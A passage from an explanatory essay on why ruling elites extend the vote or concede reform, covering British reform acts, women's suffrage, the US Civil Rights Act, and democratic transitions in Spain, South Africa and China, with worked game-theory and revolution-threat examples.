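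The people who gain most from reform are loyal voters, the ones parties pay least attention to. In a referendum they could vote for reform directly. When reform is one item in a party's programme, some of them have to vote for a party they dislike to get it, and the model predicts that they will do so only if they care enough about the benefits in later years.

Public spending in the nineteenth century mostly fits the theory. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads. Poor relief fell from a peak of 2 percent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. While Parliament was widening the vote for itself and for town councils, it narrowed the vote for the bodies that ran poor relief, where a rich property owner could cast up to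 six votes. This would have been strange if the main purpose of reform was to buy off the poor. But workers did gain in other ways, since Parliament legalised strikes after 1867 and taxes became more progressive after 1870.

The theory is more convincing for the 1830s than for 1867. Nearly all the politicians whom Lizzeri and Persico quote on patronage were speaking around the time of the Reform Act of 1832 or the municipal reform of 1835. Lord John Russell, who later led the Liberals, had shown the Commons in 1822 that MPs for the smallest boroughs backed spending he considered wasteful by 19 to 1, while those for the largest opposed it by 66 to 47. In 1867, Disraeli wanted to beat the Liberals. The model is designed to exclude that motive, since it assumes that new voters lean towards neither party. Aidt and Franck list electoral advantage and a shift in public spending as separate explanations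 of why elites extend the vote. The shift in spending may help to explain why so few voters fought a reform made for electoral advantage.

### Votes for women

Britain in 1867 is one case, and an unusual one. Women's suffrage provides many more. *Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) sorts countries by how women got the vote. In about 44 percent, some men could vote before women could. In another 28 percent, a conqueror or colonial power imposed women's suffrage, and 15 percent enfranchised both sexes at once. The rest followed a mixed path, often when democracy returned after a dictatorship.

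Her explanation applies to the first group, where men who already had the vote had to decide whether to share it. She argues that politicians agreed when they faced serious competition and believed women would support their party. A large suffrage movement helped persuade them, because it gave them some idea of how women would vote and could bring those women to the polls.

Teele looked at who was in power when women won the vote in 32 countries in Europe, Latin America and Central Asia, and found a nearly even split between left, centre and right, although the left was in power in seven of the twelve Latin American countries. The split suggests that conviction was not the main cause, because left-wing governments would otherwise have passed most of the reforms. Conservatives in Chile expected Catholic women to vote for them. Québec's Liberals had resisted women's suffrage but changed their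 position around 1939, when they needed women's votes to win an election. Parties that could not prevent reform often tried to choose which women got the vote. Norway began in 1907 with property owners, and Britain in 1918 with women who were older and better off.

By 1912 Britain's National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies had tens of thousands of members but little hope of moving the Liberal government, which expected reform to hurt it (Teele 2014, *Ordinary Democratization*). The Commons had passed suffrage bills from individual MPs, but these failed without the government's help. So the National Union, many of whose leaders were Liberals, made a deal with the small Labour Party. Labour put women's suffrage in its programme, and the suffragists gave it money and campaign workers to fight Liberal candidates in by-elections.

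The deal had little effect on Parliament until the war brought Labour into a coalition government. Arthur Henderson, who had helped to arrange it, became the first Labour minister. Teele (2015), in *Militancy shines on the big screen*, credits his lobbying, and his threat to resign if the bill left women out, with getting women included in the Representation of the People Act of 1918. She rejects the familiar idea that women earned the vote by their war work, because French women did similar work and did not get the vote until the 1940s. But she still gives the war a substantial role, since it put Henderson in the cabinet and forced the government to change electoral law so that returning soldiers could register.

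Many US states enfranchised women before the national amendment of 1920, which makes it possible to compare them. *Remember the Ladies*, a chapter of Teele's book on the subject, concludes that women needed both a broad, non-partisan movement and a competitive state legislature to win the vote. In the University of Pennsylvania's magazine Omnia, Teele gives the example of New York City, where organising precinct by precinct reversed a referendum result in two years. She also says that the early white, middle-class activists generally avoided associating with African American women. The coalitions that persuaded politicians could include women of different classes and religions but still leave out black women.

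Most of the early suffrage states were in the West. Munshi, in *Partisan competition and women's suffrage in the United States*, also links their early start to rivalry between parties. But Braun and Kvasnicka (2010), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, found that the scarcity of women there mattered most. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, existing voters give up less when the new group is small, which could be one reason. If so, party competition may have affected the timing in states where men already had little to lose.

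Teele's two-part explanation is hard to test across countries because nobody has good figures for the size of suffrage movements over time. Turkey enfranchised women without a large local campaign. In New Zealand, according to research by Mariel Barnes that Teele cites, politicians used their beliefs about female character, rather than information from the movement, to guess how women would vote. The evidence that parties acted from self-interest is stronger than the evidence that they always needed a movement to show them what was in their interest.

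### Birmingham's merchants settle

In the American South of the early 1960s, party competition did very little to help black people. Most of them could not vote, and the Democrats who governed the region supported segregation. In Birmingham, Alabama, campaigners turned to the owners of downtown shops, who depended partly on black customers. Some had taken down their "whites only" signs in 1962 after an earlier boycott, but put them back under pressure from Eugene "Bull" Connor, the city commissioner in charge of the police.

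A merchant who desegregated alone might lose white customers to competitors, so each had reason to wait for the others, even if the boycott was costing all of them money.

Martin Luther King and the Birmingham minister Fred Shuttlesworth began a new boycott and a series of marches in April 1963. In early May, Connor's men turned fire hoses and dogs on marchers, many of them schoolchildren, and photographs of the attacks spread around the world. The city's white leaders were already divided. Voters had just replaced the commission Connor sat on and elected a more moderate segregationist as mayor, but Connor and his fellow commissioners refused to leave office until a court decided the matter. Business leaders bypassed both governments and negotiated with the protest leaders through their own committee, with a US Justice Department official as go-between.

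The two sides announced a settlement on 10 May. The shops would desegregate lunch counters, fitting rooms and toilets in stages over 90 days, and hire some black staff for jobs that only white people had held. They made these changes together, so no owner had to go first. Sidney Smyer, the property executive who led the business side, had been a committed segregationist for years. He and his colleagues wanted to stop losing money and repair the city's reputation with investors.

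The settlement covered a few streets of one city, and it didn't bind anyone who rejected it. Bombs went off the next night at the home of King's brother and at the motel where King had been staying. The protests had a larger effect in Washington. President John F. Kennedy had been holding back a strong civil rights bill, partly because he needed southern Democrats in Congress for the rest of his programme. On 11 June he announced one on television. It would require hotels, restaurants and theatres across the country to serve everyone, as the Birmingham merchants had agreed to do.

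### Republican votes for a Democratic president's bill

Kennedy's party had large majorities in Congress but could not have passed the bill alone, because Southern Democrats were almost unanimously against it. In February 1964, three months after Kennedy's assassination, the House of Representatives approved it by 290 votes to 130. Democrats voted for it by 152 to 96, and Republicans, the party out of power, by a wider margin of 138 to 34.

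Southern senators then tried to block the bill with a filibuster. Ending one required two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 took part, and no civil rights bill had ever met that threshold. On 10 June, after debate that had begun in March, the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end the filibuster. Forty-four Democrats and 27 Republicans voted in favour, while 23 Democrats and six Republicans voted against. The Democrats alone were 23 votes short, so five of the 27 Republicans could have stopped the bill by voting no.

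This gave their leader, Everett Dirksen of Illinois, considerable bargaining power, which he used to weaken enforcement. The amended bill gave states with their own anti-discrimination agencies the first chance to handle many complaints, and generally let the attorney general sue businesses only where he saw a pattern of discrimination. But it kept the bans on segregation in public places and discrimination in employment. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 2 July.

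Electoral rivalry explains part of this. Black migration had made black voters important in several large northern states, where both parties wanted their votes, and Kennedy's narrow victory in 1960 had depended on their support. Republicans also had almost no seats in the South to lose. But Republican senators from Nebraska and South Dakota, where few black people lived, also voted to end the filibuster. Churches had lobbied hard in the Midwest, and some Republicans still thought of theirs as the party of Abraham Lincoln. Conscience may have mattered more to these senators than winning votes, although senators with no segregationist constituents risked little by following it.

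Five months later the parties' positions on the issue looked very different. The Republican candidate for president was Barry Goldwater, one of the six Republicans who had voted to keep the filibuster going. He lost badly but carried five states in the Deep South, while black voters elsewhere moved overwhelmingly to Johnson. The Republicans who had supplied the decisive votes for the Act got little credit from the people it helped.

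## When have rulers reformed to save their own position?

Disraeli hoped that reform would win something for his party. Other rulers have conceded reform because they thought they would lose more by refusing. In the best-known theory of such concessions, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that rich rulers often can't placate the poor with money, because the poor don't expect the money to keep coming. Otherwise, a frightened government should prefer to hand out some money, which would be cheaper than giving votes to poor people who will tax the rich, and would let it keep power.

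Revolt is possible only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, when enough people are angry and organised. Once the danger passes, the government has no reason to keep paying the poor, so they don't believe a promise that it will. Economists call this a commitment problem. Giving poor people the vote solves it because they can then set taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolt.

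### The theory in numbers

In a hypothetical country, 75 poor people earn £10 a year each and 25 rich people earn £42 each. The rich govern and levy no taxes. The highest possible rate is 50 percent, since above that people would move their money into activities the state can't tax. At 50 percent, everyone would pay half their income and receive £9, an equal share of the proceeds. A poor person would end up with £14 and a rich person with £30.

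A revolution would destroy half the economy and leave the rich with nothing. The poor would share what remained, £12 each a year. Suppose also that people value a pound received in any year at 90 percent of a pound received the year before. A steady income is then worth ten times its yearly amount.

| What a poor person gets | This year | Average in later years | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|
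| No concession | £10 | £10 | £100 |
| Transfers only when revolt threatens, one year in 20 | £14 | £10.20 | £105.80 |
| Revolution | £12 | £12 | £120 |
| Transfers only when revolt threatens, three years in five | £14 | £12.40 | £125.60 |
| The vote | £14 | £14 | £140 |

If the poor can threaten revolt only once in 20 years, even the most generous temporary transfer is worth less to them than a revolution. The vote is worth more, so granting it prevents a revolution. This costs each rich person £12 a year but leaves them with £30.

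If the poor can threaten revolt in three years out of five, temporary transfers are enough to prevent it, and the rich keep power. In this example, transfers are enough whenever the threat arises in more than about 44 percent of years. A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because a frequent threat makes promises of money believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in nineteenth-century Europe. Germany's rulers introduced a welfare state but kept control of the government. German men could vote after 1870, but the parliament they elected could not appoint ministers.

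Moderately frequent threats are harder to analyse. If a threat came every five years, the poor might accept a single year's transfer as long as they expected to get the vote the next time, which would give rulers a reason to delay. The original paper's main result did not allow for this. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), by the same authors, amends that result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes.

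### Repression and half-measures

The rulers in this model have no army, and they must give the vote to everyone or no one. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) lets them use force or give the vote to only some people. A tough government can crush a revolt without any loss to itself, so it concedes nothing. A flexible one can also win, but it would lose more by fighting than by giving the vote to the middle class, who would tax the rich only moderately. A weak one would be defeated, so it has to offer full democracy.

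These choices depend on the poor knowing which kind of government they face. If they don't, a limited concession is risky. A tough government would never offer one, so the poor learn from the offer that their rulers may be weak, and they may revolt to get more. A government that fears this has to choose between repression and full democracy. Repression is more likely in very unequal countries, where democracy would cost the rich more. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Tocqueville's view that Louis XVI made the mistake of offering a limited concession in 1789, when he called the Estates-General, which had not met since 1614, and so revealed how weak his regime was.

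Britain's Reform Act of 1832 was a limited concession in the middle of serious unrest, and no revolution followed it.

### The quarrel that brought down Wellington

Before 1832, at most 3 percent of the English population could vote. Landowners and other patrons effectively chose the MPs for many constituencies, while Manchester, Birmingham and Leeds had no MPs of their own. Tory governments had defended this system for most of the previous 25 years.

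Britain's Tory party split over religion. Catholics could not sit in Parliament, but in 1828 the Irish campaigner Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic, won a by-election in County Clare. The prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, feared civil war in Ireland if the Commons refused to seat him. Wellington and Robert Peel, the leading Tory in the Commons, dropped their long opposition to Catholic emancipation and carried it in 1829. They also took the vote from most of Ireland's poorer voters.

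Many Tories felt betrayed. A few of these "Ultras" became reformers because they thought a Commons full of patrons' nominees had let ministers ignore Protestant opinion. In November 1830 Wellington, replying to the Whig leader Earl Grey, told the Lords that the existing system had the country's confidence and that he would resist any change to it. The Peel Web's *The Duke of Wellington and Reform* reprints the speech. Two weeks later some Ultras joined the Whigs in a vote on royal finances, and the government lost by 233 to 204. Wellington resigned, and Grey took office committed to reform.

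Most Ultras did not want what the reformers wanted. Their quarrel with Wellington still removed the government that stood in the reformers' way.

### What Grey meant by revolution

In his first speech as prime minister, Grey told the Lords, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution." Acemoglu and Robinson quote a version of this as evidence that he feared an uprising. In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2024) found that they had joined it to a remark from a November 1831 newspaper and given the wrong year for the speech. He also thinks that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping electoral change, such as votes for all men, rather than an uprising, and that Grey believed a modest reform would satisfy the public and make anything larger unnecessary.

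The rest of the passage partly supports Osborne. Grey said that anyone who rejected a limited reform must "expect revolution and not reform", which sounds like a comment on rival programmes. But he also ruled out "sudden change and violent disturbance", and he was speaking on 22 November 1830, in the month when rural riots peaked. He may not have distinguished the two dangers as sharply as Osborne does, but on either reading he wanted to give up a little to keep the rest.

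Grey was open about who would benefit from the bill. He told King William IV that it would work "rather favourably than otherwise for the landed interest", according to Alistair Lexden. Brock's *The Great Reform Act (1832)* quotes him telling the Lords in October 1831 that it would put "the respectability, the wealth, and the intelligence of the country" behind whoever governed next. Having the vote would give prosperous townspeople a reason to defend the system, when they might otherwise lead the poor against the aristocracy.

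### Fifteen months in Parliament

Lord John Russell introduced the bill in March 1831, and on 22 March it passed its second reading in the Commons by 302 votes to 301. The government then lost a vote on a detail, and Grey persuaded the King to call an election. The Whigs won it easily, and in July a new version of the bill passed its second reading by 367 votes to 231.

On 8 October the Lords rejected it by 41 votes. Rioters in Nottingham burned down the castle of the Duke of Newcastle, a prominent opponent, and at the end of the month a crowd in Bristol destroyed much of the city centre. In April 1832 the Lords passed a third version at second reading by nine votes, but in May they passed a hostile amendment.

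Grey asked the King to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition. The King refused, and Grey resigned. Wellington tried to form a government but failed, partly because Peel would not join. Meanwhile reformers held mass meetings, threatened to stop paying taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the banks. The King brought Grey back and promised him the peers. Most of the bill's opponents then stayed away, and the bill passed its last vote in the Lords by 106 to 22. Osborne notes that no new peers were needed.

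The Lords held out after the riots of October, but finally gave way when Grey threatened to swamp their majority with new members. That threat came from inside the elite, since only the King could create peers. Public disorder also mattered, because it helped stop Wellington from governing and left the King with nobody else to turn to.

### How the Swing riots changed an election

The rural riots of 1830 allow a more precise test of whether unrest helped reform. They began in August near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread across southern England. Poor farm labourers, often short of work and angry about new threshing machines, broke the machines, burned haystacks and demanded money. Their threatening letters often carried the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing. The labourers could not vote, and there is little evidence that they were campaigning to reform Parliament.

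Most of the riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was nearly a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby elected more Whigs in 1831, after allowing for earlier election results, patronage, local occupations and other differences.

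Each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats. Across England, their average share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. They call this about half of the increase, but it is 38 percent by their figures.

This simple comparison could mislead if labourers tended to riot in places where voters were already changing their minds for some other reason. The riots had spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, to predict how many riots each place would have. Walking time should not have affected the swing to the Whigs in any other way, at least after allowing for links to London, types of farming and similar factors. With this method, the estimated effect is 2.53 points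 per riot, more than five times the estimate from the simple comparison.

The second estimate is hard to take literally. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would imply an effect of 24 points. The Whigs' whole gain was only about 14 points, so they would have lost ground without the riots. A third method, which matched constituencies that had seen more than one riot with similar ones that had not, gives an average effect of about 11 points. The study is stronger evidence that the riots helped the Whigs than it is for the size of the effect.

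Aidt and Franck's checks make the basic finding more believable. The Swing riots don't predict how well the Whigs had done in the elections of 1826 and 1830, before most of the riots happened. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no clear effect, which fits the idea that voters were reacting to fires they could see. The walking-time method is more fragile, because distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicts the riots well once they control for each constituency's latitude and longitude. The result still holds up under a statistical test designed for that problem.

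The election was also only one of the bill's obstacles. Riots can't explain why the Whig leaders wanted reform, since they had favoured it for years. Aidt and Franck think reform would have come eventually without the riots, but not in 1832. Their *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019) studied the one-vote division of March 1831 and found that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role. Some MPs also stood to gain from the bill's redistribution of seats. Violence in towns had some influence on how MPs voted, but violence in the countryside had none. Voters living near the burning haystacks seem to have responded more than MPs did.

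### What the Act withheld

The 1832 Act took seats from tiny boroughs and gave them to industrial towns and the counties. It also set the £10 qualification for borough voters that Disraeli's Act later relaxed. The electorate grew from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Most working men still could not vote, and the Act was the first law to state that voters had to be male. Voting stayed public until 1872, so landlords and employers could see how people voted.

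The farm labourers whose riots had helped the bill got nothing from it. Grey's government sent troops against them, set up special courts and transported hundreds to Australia. It repressed one group and made concessions to another, whereas the theory treats repression and concession as alternatives. Two years after the bill passed, the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

All this fits badly with the 2000 model, in which rulers give the vote to the people who threaten them, and those people then vote for transfers to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge in a footnote that, in their model, extending the vote to only part of the population would have no value as a commitment unless it gave the poor a majority. Most of their evidence of redistribution in Britain also comes from after the later Reform Acts. For example, the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent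 in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

In Aidt and Franck's version, which fits 1832 better, voters feared that discontented members of the middle and upper classes might use the labourers' anger to start a revolution. A limited reform would satisfy the people capable of leading a revolution, making the labourers much less dangerous.

Some radicals saw this happening. A letter in the *Poor Man's Guardian* of 19 November 1831, which Osborne reproduces, compared the government to a rich man who owes 20 men a sovereign each. When they all demand payment, he pays the five strongest in full and asks them to keep the other 15 away. The letter told working men that the bill would give them "absolutely nothing". It also quoted Grey as saying he wanted to end hopes of annual parliaments, universal suffrage and the secret ballot.

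### Peel splits his party over bread

The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which kept bread prices and landowners' rents high. From the late 1830s the Anti-Corn Law League, funded mainly by manufacturers, campaigned to abolish them. Peel became prime minister in 1841 as leader of a Conservative Party that expected him to defend the laws.

By 1845 Peel had stopped believing the main argument for the Corn Laws, that wages rose and fell with the price of food. That autumn, blight ruined much of Ireland's potato crop, and he thought the government could not go on taxing food during a famine. But he planned to phase out the duties over three years, which suggests that relieving the famine wasn't his only aim. He also worried that if the aristocracy kept defending high bread prices, the Anti-Corn Law League would turn a dispute about tariffs into an attack on the aristocracy's right to govern. His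 fear was milder than Grey's, since nobody expected a revolution in 1846, but his remedy was similar.

Most of Peel's cabinet resisted repeal, and he resigned in December 1845. Russell, by now the Whig leader, had just declared for repeal but could not form a government, so Peel came back. In May 1846 the Commons passed repeal by 327 votes to 229. About two-thirds of the Conservatives who voted opposed it, so Peel needed opposition votes to win. Wellington then persuaded the Lords to accept it. The night the Lords passed it, Conservative rebels joined the Whigs to defeat Peel on an Irish bill, and he resigned for good. The Conservatives did not win another majority until 1874.

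Many of the Conservatives who followed Peel had voted with their party for protection until 1846. He gave them a conservative reason to switch by presenting repeal of the Corn Laws as a way to preserve Parliament and the landed class. Some landowners had also invested in railways and industry, so high grain prices mattered less to them.

Repeal of the Corn Laws left the landowners in control of most of the Lords and much of the Commons, and it gave nobody the vote. Peel's followers suffered more than the landowners they were trying to protect, because they lost their party.

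### Fear without a divided elite

Two years later, working people pressed a much more united elite. The Chartists, a mass movement for votes for all men, called a huge meeting in London in April 1848, when revolutions were spreading across Europe. The government filled the capital with troops and volunteer constables, many of them from the middle class that had won the vote in 1832. In July the Commons rejected a motion for household suffrage and the secret ballot by a majority of 267, according to Econlib's *Vol. II, Parliamentary Reform, Speech 1*.

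This suggests, but doesn't prove, that fear produces reform only when the elite is split. Ministers in 1848 were confident that they could keep order, so they had less to fear. Their confidence probably came partly from the elite's unity. In 1832, by contrast, Wellington had been unable even to form a cabinet.

In Sweden, by contrast, the elite was already divided when the threat grew, but the reformers still needed unrest to get their reform through. A coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats took office in 1917 and proposed wider voting rights, but Conservatives in parliament blocked the proposal. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the Conservatives gave way late in 1918, after revolution in Germany and a wave of workers' protests at home.

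*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* (Aidt, Leon and colleagues) reports that credible threats of revolution have also prompted reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But rulers who choose to give up some power to keep the rest are probably a minority. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman 2020) examines every democratization since 1800 and finds that theories of deliberate choice, including those based on fear of revolution, help to explain at most about a third. In the other cases, the rulers were trying to hold on to power and miscalculated.

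## How have divisions inside dictatorships led to democracy?

Grey and Peel could count votes in Parliament before they committed themselves. An official who wants to open up a dictatorship usually can't tell in advance how many others will back him, and if he overestimates his support he may lose his career or his freedom. The political scientist Adam Przeworski analysed this predicament in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*. Suppose a change needs the backing of eight of a regime's 20 leading figures. Anyone who backs it with only five others will probably suffer for it, but anyone who stays loyal while eight others back it also ends up on the losing side. So each watches the rest, and people can switch sides within days even if their interests haven't changed for years.

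Przeworski argued that many supposed causes of a transition, such as a dictator's approaching death, an economic crisis, mass unrest or foreign pressure, work as signals. They lead insiders to expect that somebody will act, which makes it risky to wait. He thought a regime begins to break down when some of its members look for support outside it.

### A game with four players

Members of a dictatorship who seek support outside it may find allies they can't control. Przeworski (1991), in *Transitions to democracy*, describes the problem of transition as reaching democracy without being "killed by those who have arms or starved by those who control productive resources".

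He modeled this as a game. Hard-liners and soft-liners share power inside the regime. Outside it, moderates would accept a limited democracy that protects some of the old rulers' interests, while radicals want to sweep them away. The soft-liners must choose whether to side with the hard-liners or the moderates, and the moderates must choose whether to side with the soft-liners or the radicals. The values in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

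| Soft-liners side with | Moderates side with | Result | Value to soft-liners | Value to moderates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-liners | Radicals | Unreformed dictatorship | 3 | 1 |
| Hard-liners | Soft-liners | Dictatorship with concessions | 8 (4 with strikes) | 3 |
| Moderates | Radicals | Democracy without guarantees | 1 | 9 (5 if they fear the radicals) |
| Moderates | Soft-liners | Democracy with guarantees | 6 | 7 |

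Without strikes, the soft-liners do better by siding with the hard-liners, whatever the moderates do. They get 3 instead of 1 if the moderates join the radicals, and 8 instead of 6 if the moderates make a deal. The moderates can predict this, so they take the concessions, and the dictatorship survives in a milder form.

If the radicals can keep strikes going even after the regime makes concessions, that outcome is worth 4 to the soft-liners instead of 8, so they would prefer democracy with guarantees. But once they open up, the moderates can join the radicals, drop the guarantees and get 9 instead of 7. Soft-liners who expect this will side with the hard-liners again. The moderates would then settle for concessions, which would tempt the soft-liners to open up again, so no pair of choices is stable.

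The moderates' fear of the radicals can end this cycle. If the moderates think the radicals would purge them next, or provoke the army into a coup, democracy without guarantees may be worth only 5 to them. In that case they keep to the deal, and neither side gains by changing partners.

The moderates still need the radicals, though. If strikes lower the soft-liners' payoff by less than 2 points, the dictatorship remains their best choice and they have no reason to negotiate. The moderates are in the strongest position when the radicals can disrupt the country but can't dictate the settlement.

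Wikisum's *Przeworski*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, describes a second way to reach a deal, in which the radicals themselves accept a limited democracy and pursue their aims within it. Either arrangement is fragile because a later elected government may repeal the guarantees, and the army knows this. The rulers therefore have trouble believing the opposition's promises, much as the poor don't believe the promises of the rich in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

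A simpler version of the game treats the regime and the opposition as one player each. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, found that compromise is then stable in a single round only if both sides rank it first, although he noted that real opponents face each other repeatedly. Neither side has to believe in democracy to rank it first. In the example above, the soft-liners end up preferring democracy with guarantees because they are afraid of strikes, and the moderates because they are afraid of their own allies.

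### Spain's parliament abolishes itself

Huntington, in *How Countries Democratize*, classes Francisco Franco's Spain as a personal dictatorship. Such regimes seldom split unless the economy collapses, but they are especially vulnerable when the leader dies, according to Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*

Franco died in November 1975. King Juan Carlos, his chosen successor as head of state, at first kept Franco's last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, who offered only limited reforms. Spain lost roughly ten times as many working hours to strikes in 1976 as in 1975. In March 1976, police in the city of Vitoria broke up a strikers' meeting in a church and killed five people. In July the King replaced Arias with Adolfo Suárez, who had run the Movement, the only political organisation Franco had allowed.

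Suárez proposed a Law for Political Reform, which would replace Franco's parliament, the Cortes, with two chambers elected mainly by universal suffrage. On 18 November 1976 the Cortes approved it by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions.

Members had several reasons to vote to abolish their own chamber. Suárez used the procedure in Franco's own laws, so a loyal Francoist could support the change without feeling that he had broken his oath. Some members hoped to sit in the new parliament, and conservatives had obtained election rules that favoured thinly populated provinces. Members also had to announce their votes aloud, so once the bill looked certain to pass, opposing it would achieve little and would displease the government and the King.

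The opposition had tested its strength six days earlier with a one-day general strike. Hundreds of thousands of workers joined, but they didn't bring the country to a halt. The regime had reason to think it could survive for some time but would keep facing strikes. Soft-liners in the game negotiate in roughly this situation.

Suárez then had to deal with the Communist Party, which many officers regarded as the most dangerous in Spain. He had let senior generals believe he would not legalise it. In January 1977 far-right gunmen killed five people at a labour lawyers' office in Madrid linked to the party. The Communists responded with a large, disciplined funeral and no reprisals. Suárez legalised the party in April, and it accepted the monarchy and the national flag. These concessions and its earlier restraint made it an acceptable partner.

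During the campaign for Spain's June 1977 election, Suárez said that the future was not written, because only the people could write it. Przeworski quotes the remark to show that a democratic bargain can't guarantee particular outcomes. Nobody could promise Franco's supporters a permanent tax rate, for example, because a new majority might change it. Suárez could offer them only rules that gave them a fair chance. His new party won the election with about 34 percent of the vote, and the Communists got about 9 percent.

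Scholars disagree about who drove Spain's reform. *Iberian transitions in the 1970s* says the dictatorship's authorities controlled it throughout, although under pressure from below and from within. Soto Carmona (2017) argues in *The Significance of the Political Pacts during the Transition to Democracy Processes* that civil society drove it until the June 1977 election, and that party leaders became more important when they negotiated the constitution and an economic pact.

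The strikes help explain why Arias's limited programme failed, but Suárez's legal route and the King's support probably better explain why so many Francoists accepted its replacement. *Transitions by Agreement* (Colomer, 1991) sorts the participants into six groups by how they ranked continuity, reform and a complete break with the regime. Six groups are more realistic than two camps, because people who rejected a complete break could still disagree about whether reform was better than the dictatorship.

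Some hard-liners never accepted Spain's transition to democracy. In February 1981 armed officers seized the new parliament and held its members overnight. The King ordered the army to obey the constitution, and the coup collapsed.

### South Africa's bankers and executives

In South Africa, part of the business elite broke with the government years before the government changed course. Under apartheid, the country's system of segregation and white rule, the black majority could not vote in national elections. A revolt began in the black townships south of Johannesburg in September 1984 and spread across the country. In July 1985 President P. W. Botha declared a state of emergency in many districts. Within days Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, decided to stop renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed.

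On 15 August, after his ministers had raised hopes of major reforms, Botha gave a defiant speech that announced almost none. The currency fell sharply. On 1 September the government suspended repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt.

The apartheid economy depended on foreign credit, so these banks had the power of a domestic elite even though their directors lived abroad. Chase kept lending until the townships were in revolt, which conscience can't explain. It stopped mainly to protect its money, and critics in the United States had also been attacking its business in South Africa.

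On 13 September Gavin Relly, chairman of the mining group Anglo American, led a small party of executives and newspaper editors to a game lodge in Zambia to meet Oliver Tambo and other leaders of the African National Congress (ANC). The government had banned the ANC, which was fighting a guerrilla war. Its programme called for public ownership of the mines and banks, so the executives wanted to know what would happen to their companies if it took power. The two sides did not settle that question. Botha condemned the visitors as disloyal.

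Botha yielded to neither the bankers nor the executives. In June 1986 he extended the emergency to the whole country, and the police detained tens of thousands of people. By 1987 the government had largely contained the revolt. Relly's meeting with the ANC probably made it easier for other prominent white people to talk to the organisation, but he had no power to legalise it or call off the police. Botha's officials also held secret talks with Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, but these produced no public change of policy before 1990.

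F. W. de Klerk replaced Botha as leader of the ruling National Party in February 1989, after Botha had a stroke, and became president later that year. Although he had a reputation as a conservative, he lifted the ban on the ANC and the Communist Party on 2 February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later.

The township revolt doesn't explain this timing well, because it was strongest in 1985 and 1986, when the government responded with force. But it showed that white officials could no longer run the townships without soldiers, and it frightened the banks. Without the revolt, the debt crisis and the trip to Zambia would be hard to explain.

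Financial pressure lasted longer. The United States passed tougher sanctions in October 1986, over President Reagan's veto. Companies could evade many trade restrictions at a cost, but could not easily replace foreign loans. To pay off its debts, South Africa had to export more than it imported year after year, which held back growth. In SSRC's *Democratization Revisited*, Przeworski considers how slow changes like these can alter a dictator's prospects until a compromise suddenly becomes possible.

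The end of the Cold War helps explain why the change came in 1990. The ANC had relied on Soviet weapons and training, so de Klerk could expect it to negotiate from a weaker position. White voters also had less reason to fear that majority rule would bring in a Soviet ally. But a government without debts or rebellious townships might have responded to a weaker ANC by conceding nothing. De Klerk's government already had these reasons to negotiate, and the collapse of communism probably made negotiation look safer.

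Hard-liners in the white electorate could still have stopped de Klerk. In February 1992 his party lost a by-election in Potchefstroom to the Conservative Party, which opposed the negotiations. He called a referendum of white voters for 17 March and promised to resign if he lost. Many large companies supported a Yes vote, and 68.7 percent of voters chose to continue the negotiations.

The talks still broke down within a few months. In June, after attackers killed more than 40 people in the township of Boipatong, the ANC suspended the talks and organised strikes and marches. In September it agreed with the government on terms for resuming talks. Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, then proposed that the ANC share power with the National Party for a fixed period and protect the jobs of white officials. Slovo was himself a radical, which made the proposal easier for radicals in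 the ANC to accept.

In April 1993 a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, another popular Communist leader. Mandela appealed for calm on national television, and within two months the negotiators had agreed on an election date. Mandela had shown that he could restrain his supporters, and the anger over Hani's death had made de Klerk see the danger of further delay. The ANC won the election of April 1994 with nearly 63 percent of the vote. The National Party got about 20 percent, and de Klerk became one of two deputy presidents.

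### China's army obeys

In the spring of 1989, Zhao Ziyang was general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, formally its highest post. Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the commission that controlled the army, still had the final say on important matters.

Students gathered in Beijing's Tiananmen Square in April to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reforming leader the party had forced out two years earlier. While Zhao was abroad, the party's newspaper condemned the movement as "turmoil". On 4 May Zhao publicly contradicted this, saying that most students supported the system and that the party should meet their reasonable demands through democratic and legal means.

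On 17 May, the leadership met at Deng's house and decided to impose martial law. Zhao refused to carry it out. Before dawn on 19 May he visited the students and told them he had come too late. He never appeared in public again. The party removed him from his posts in June and kept him under house arrest for most of the time until his death in 2005.

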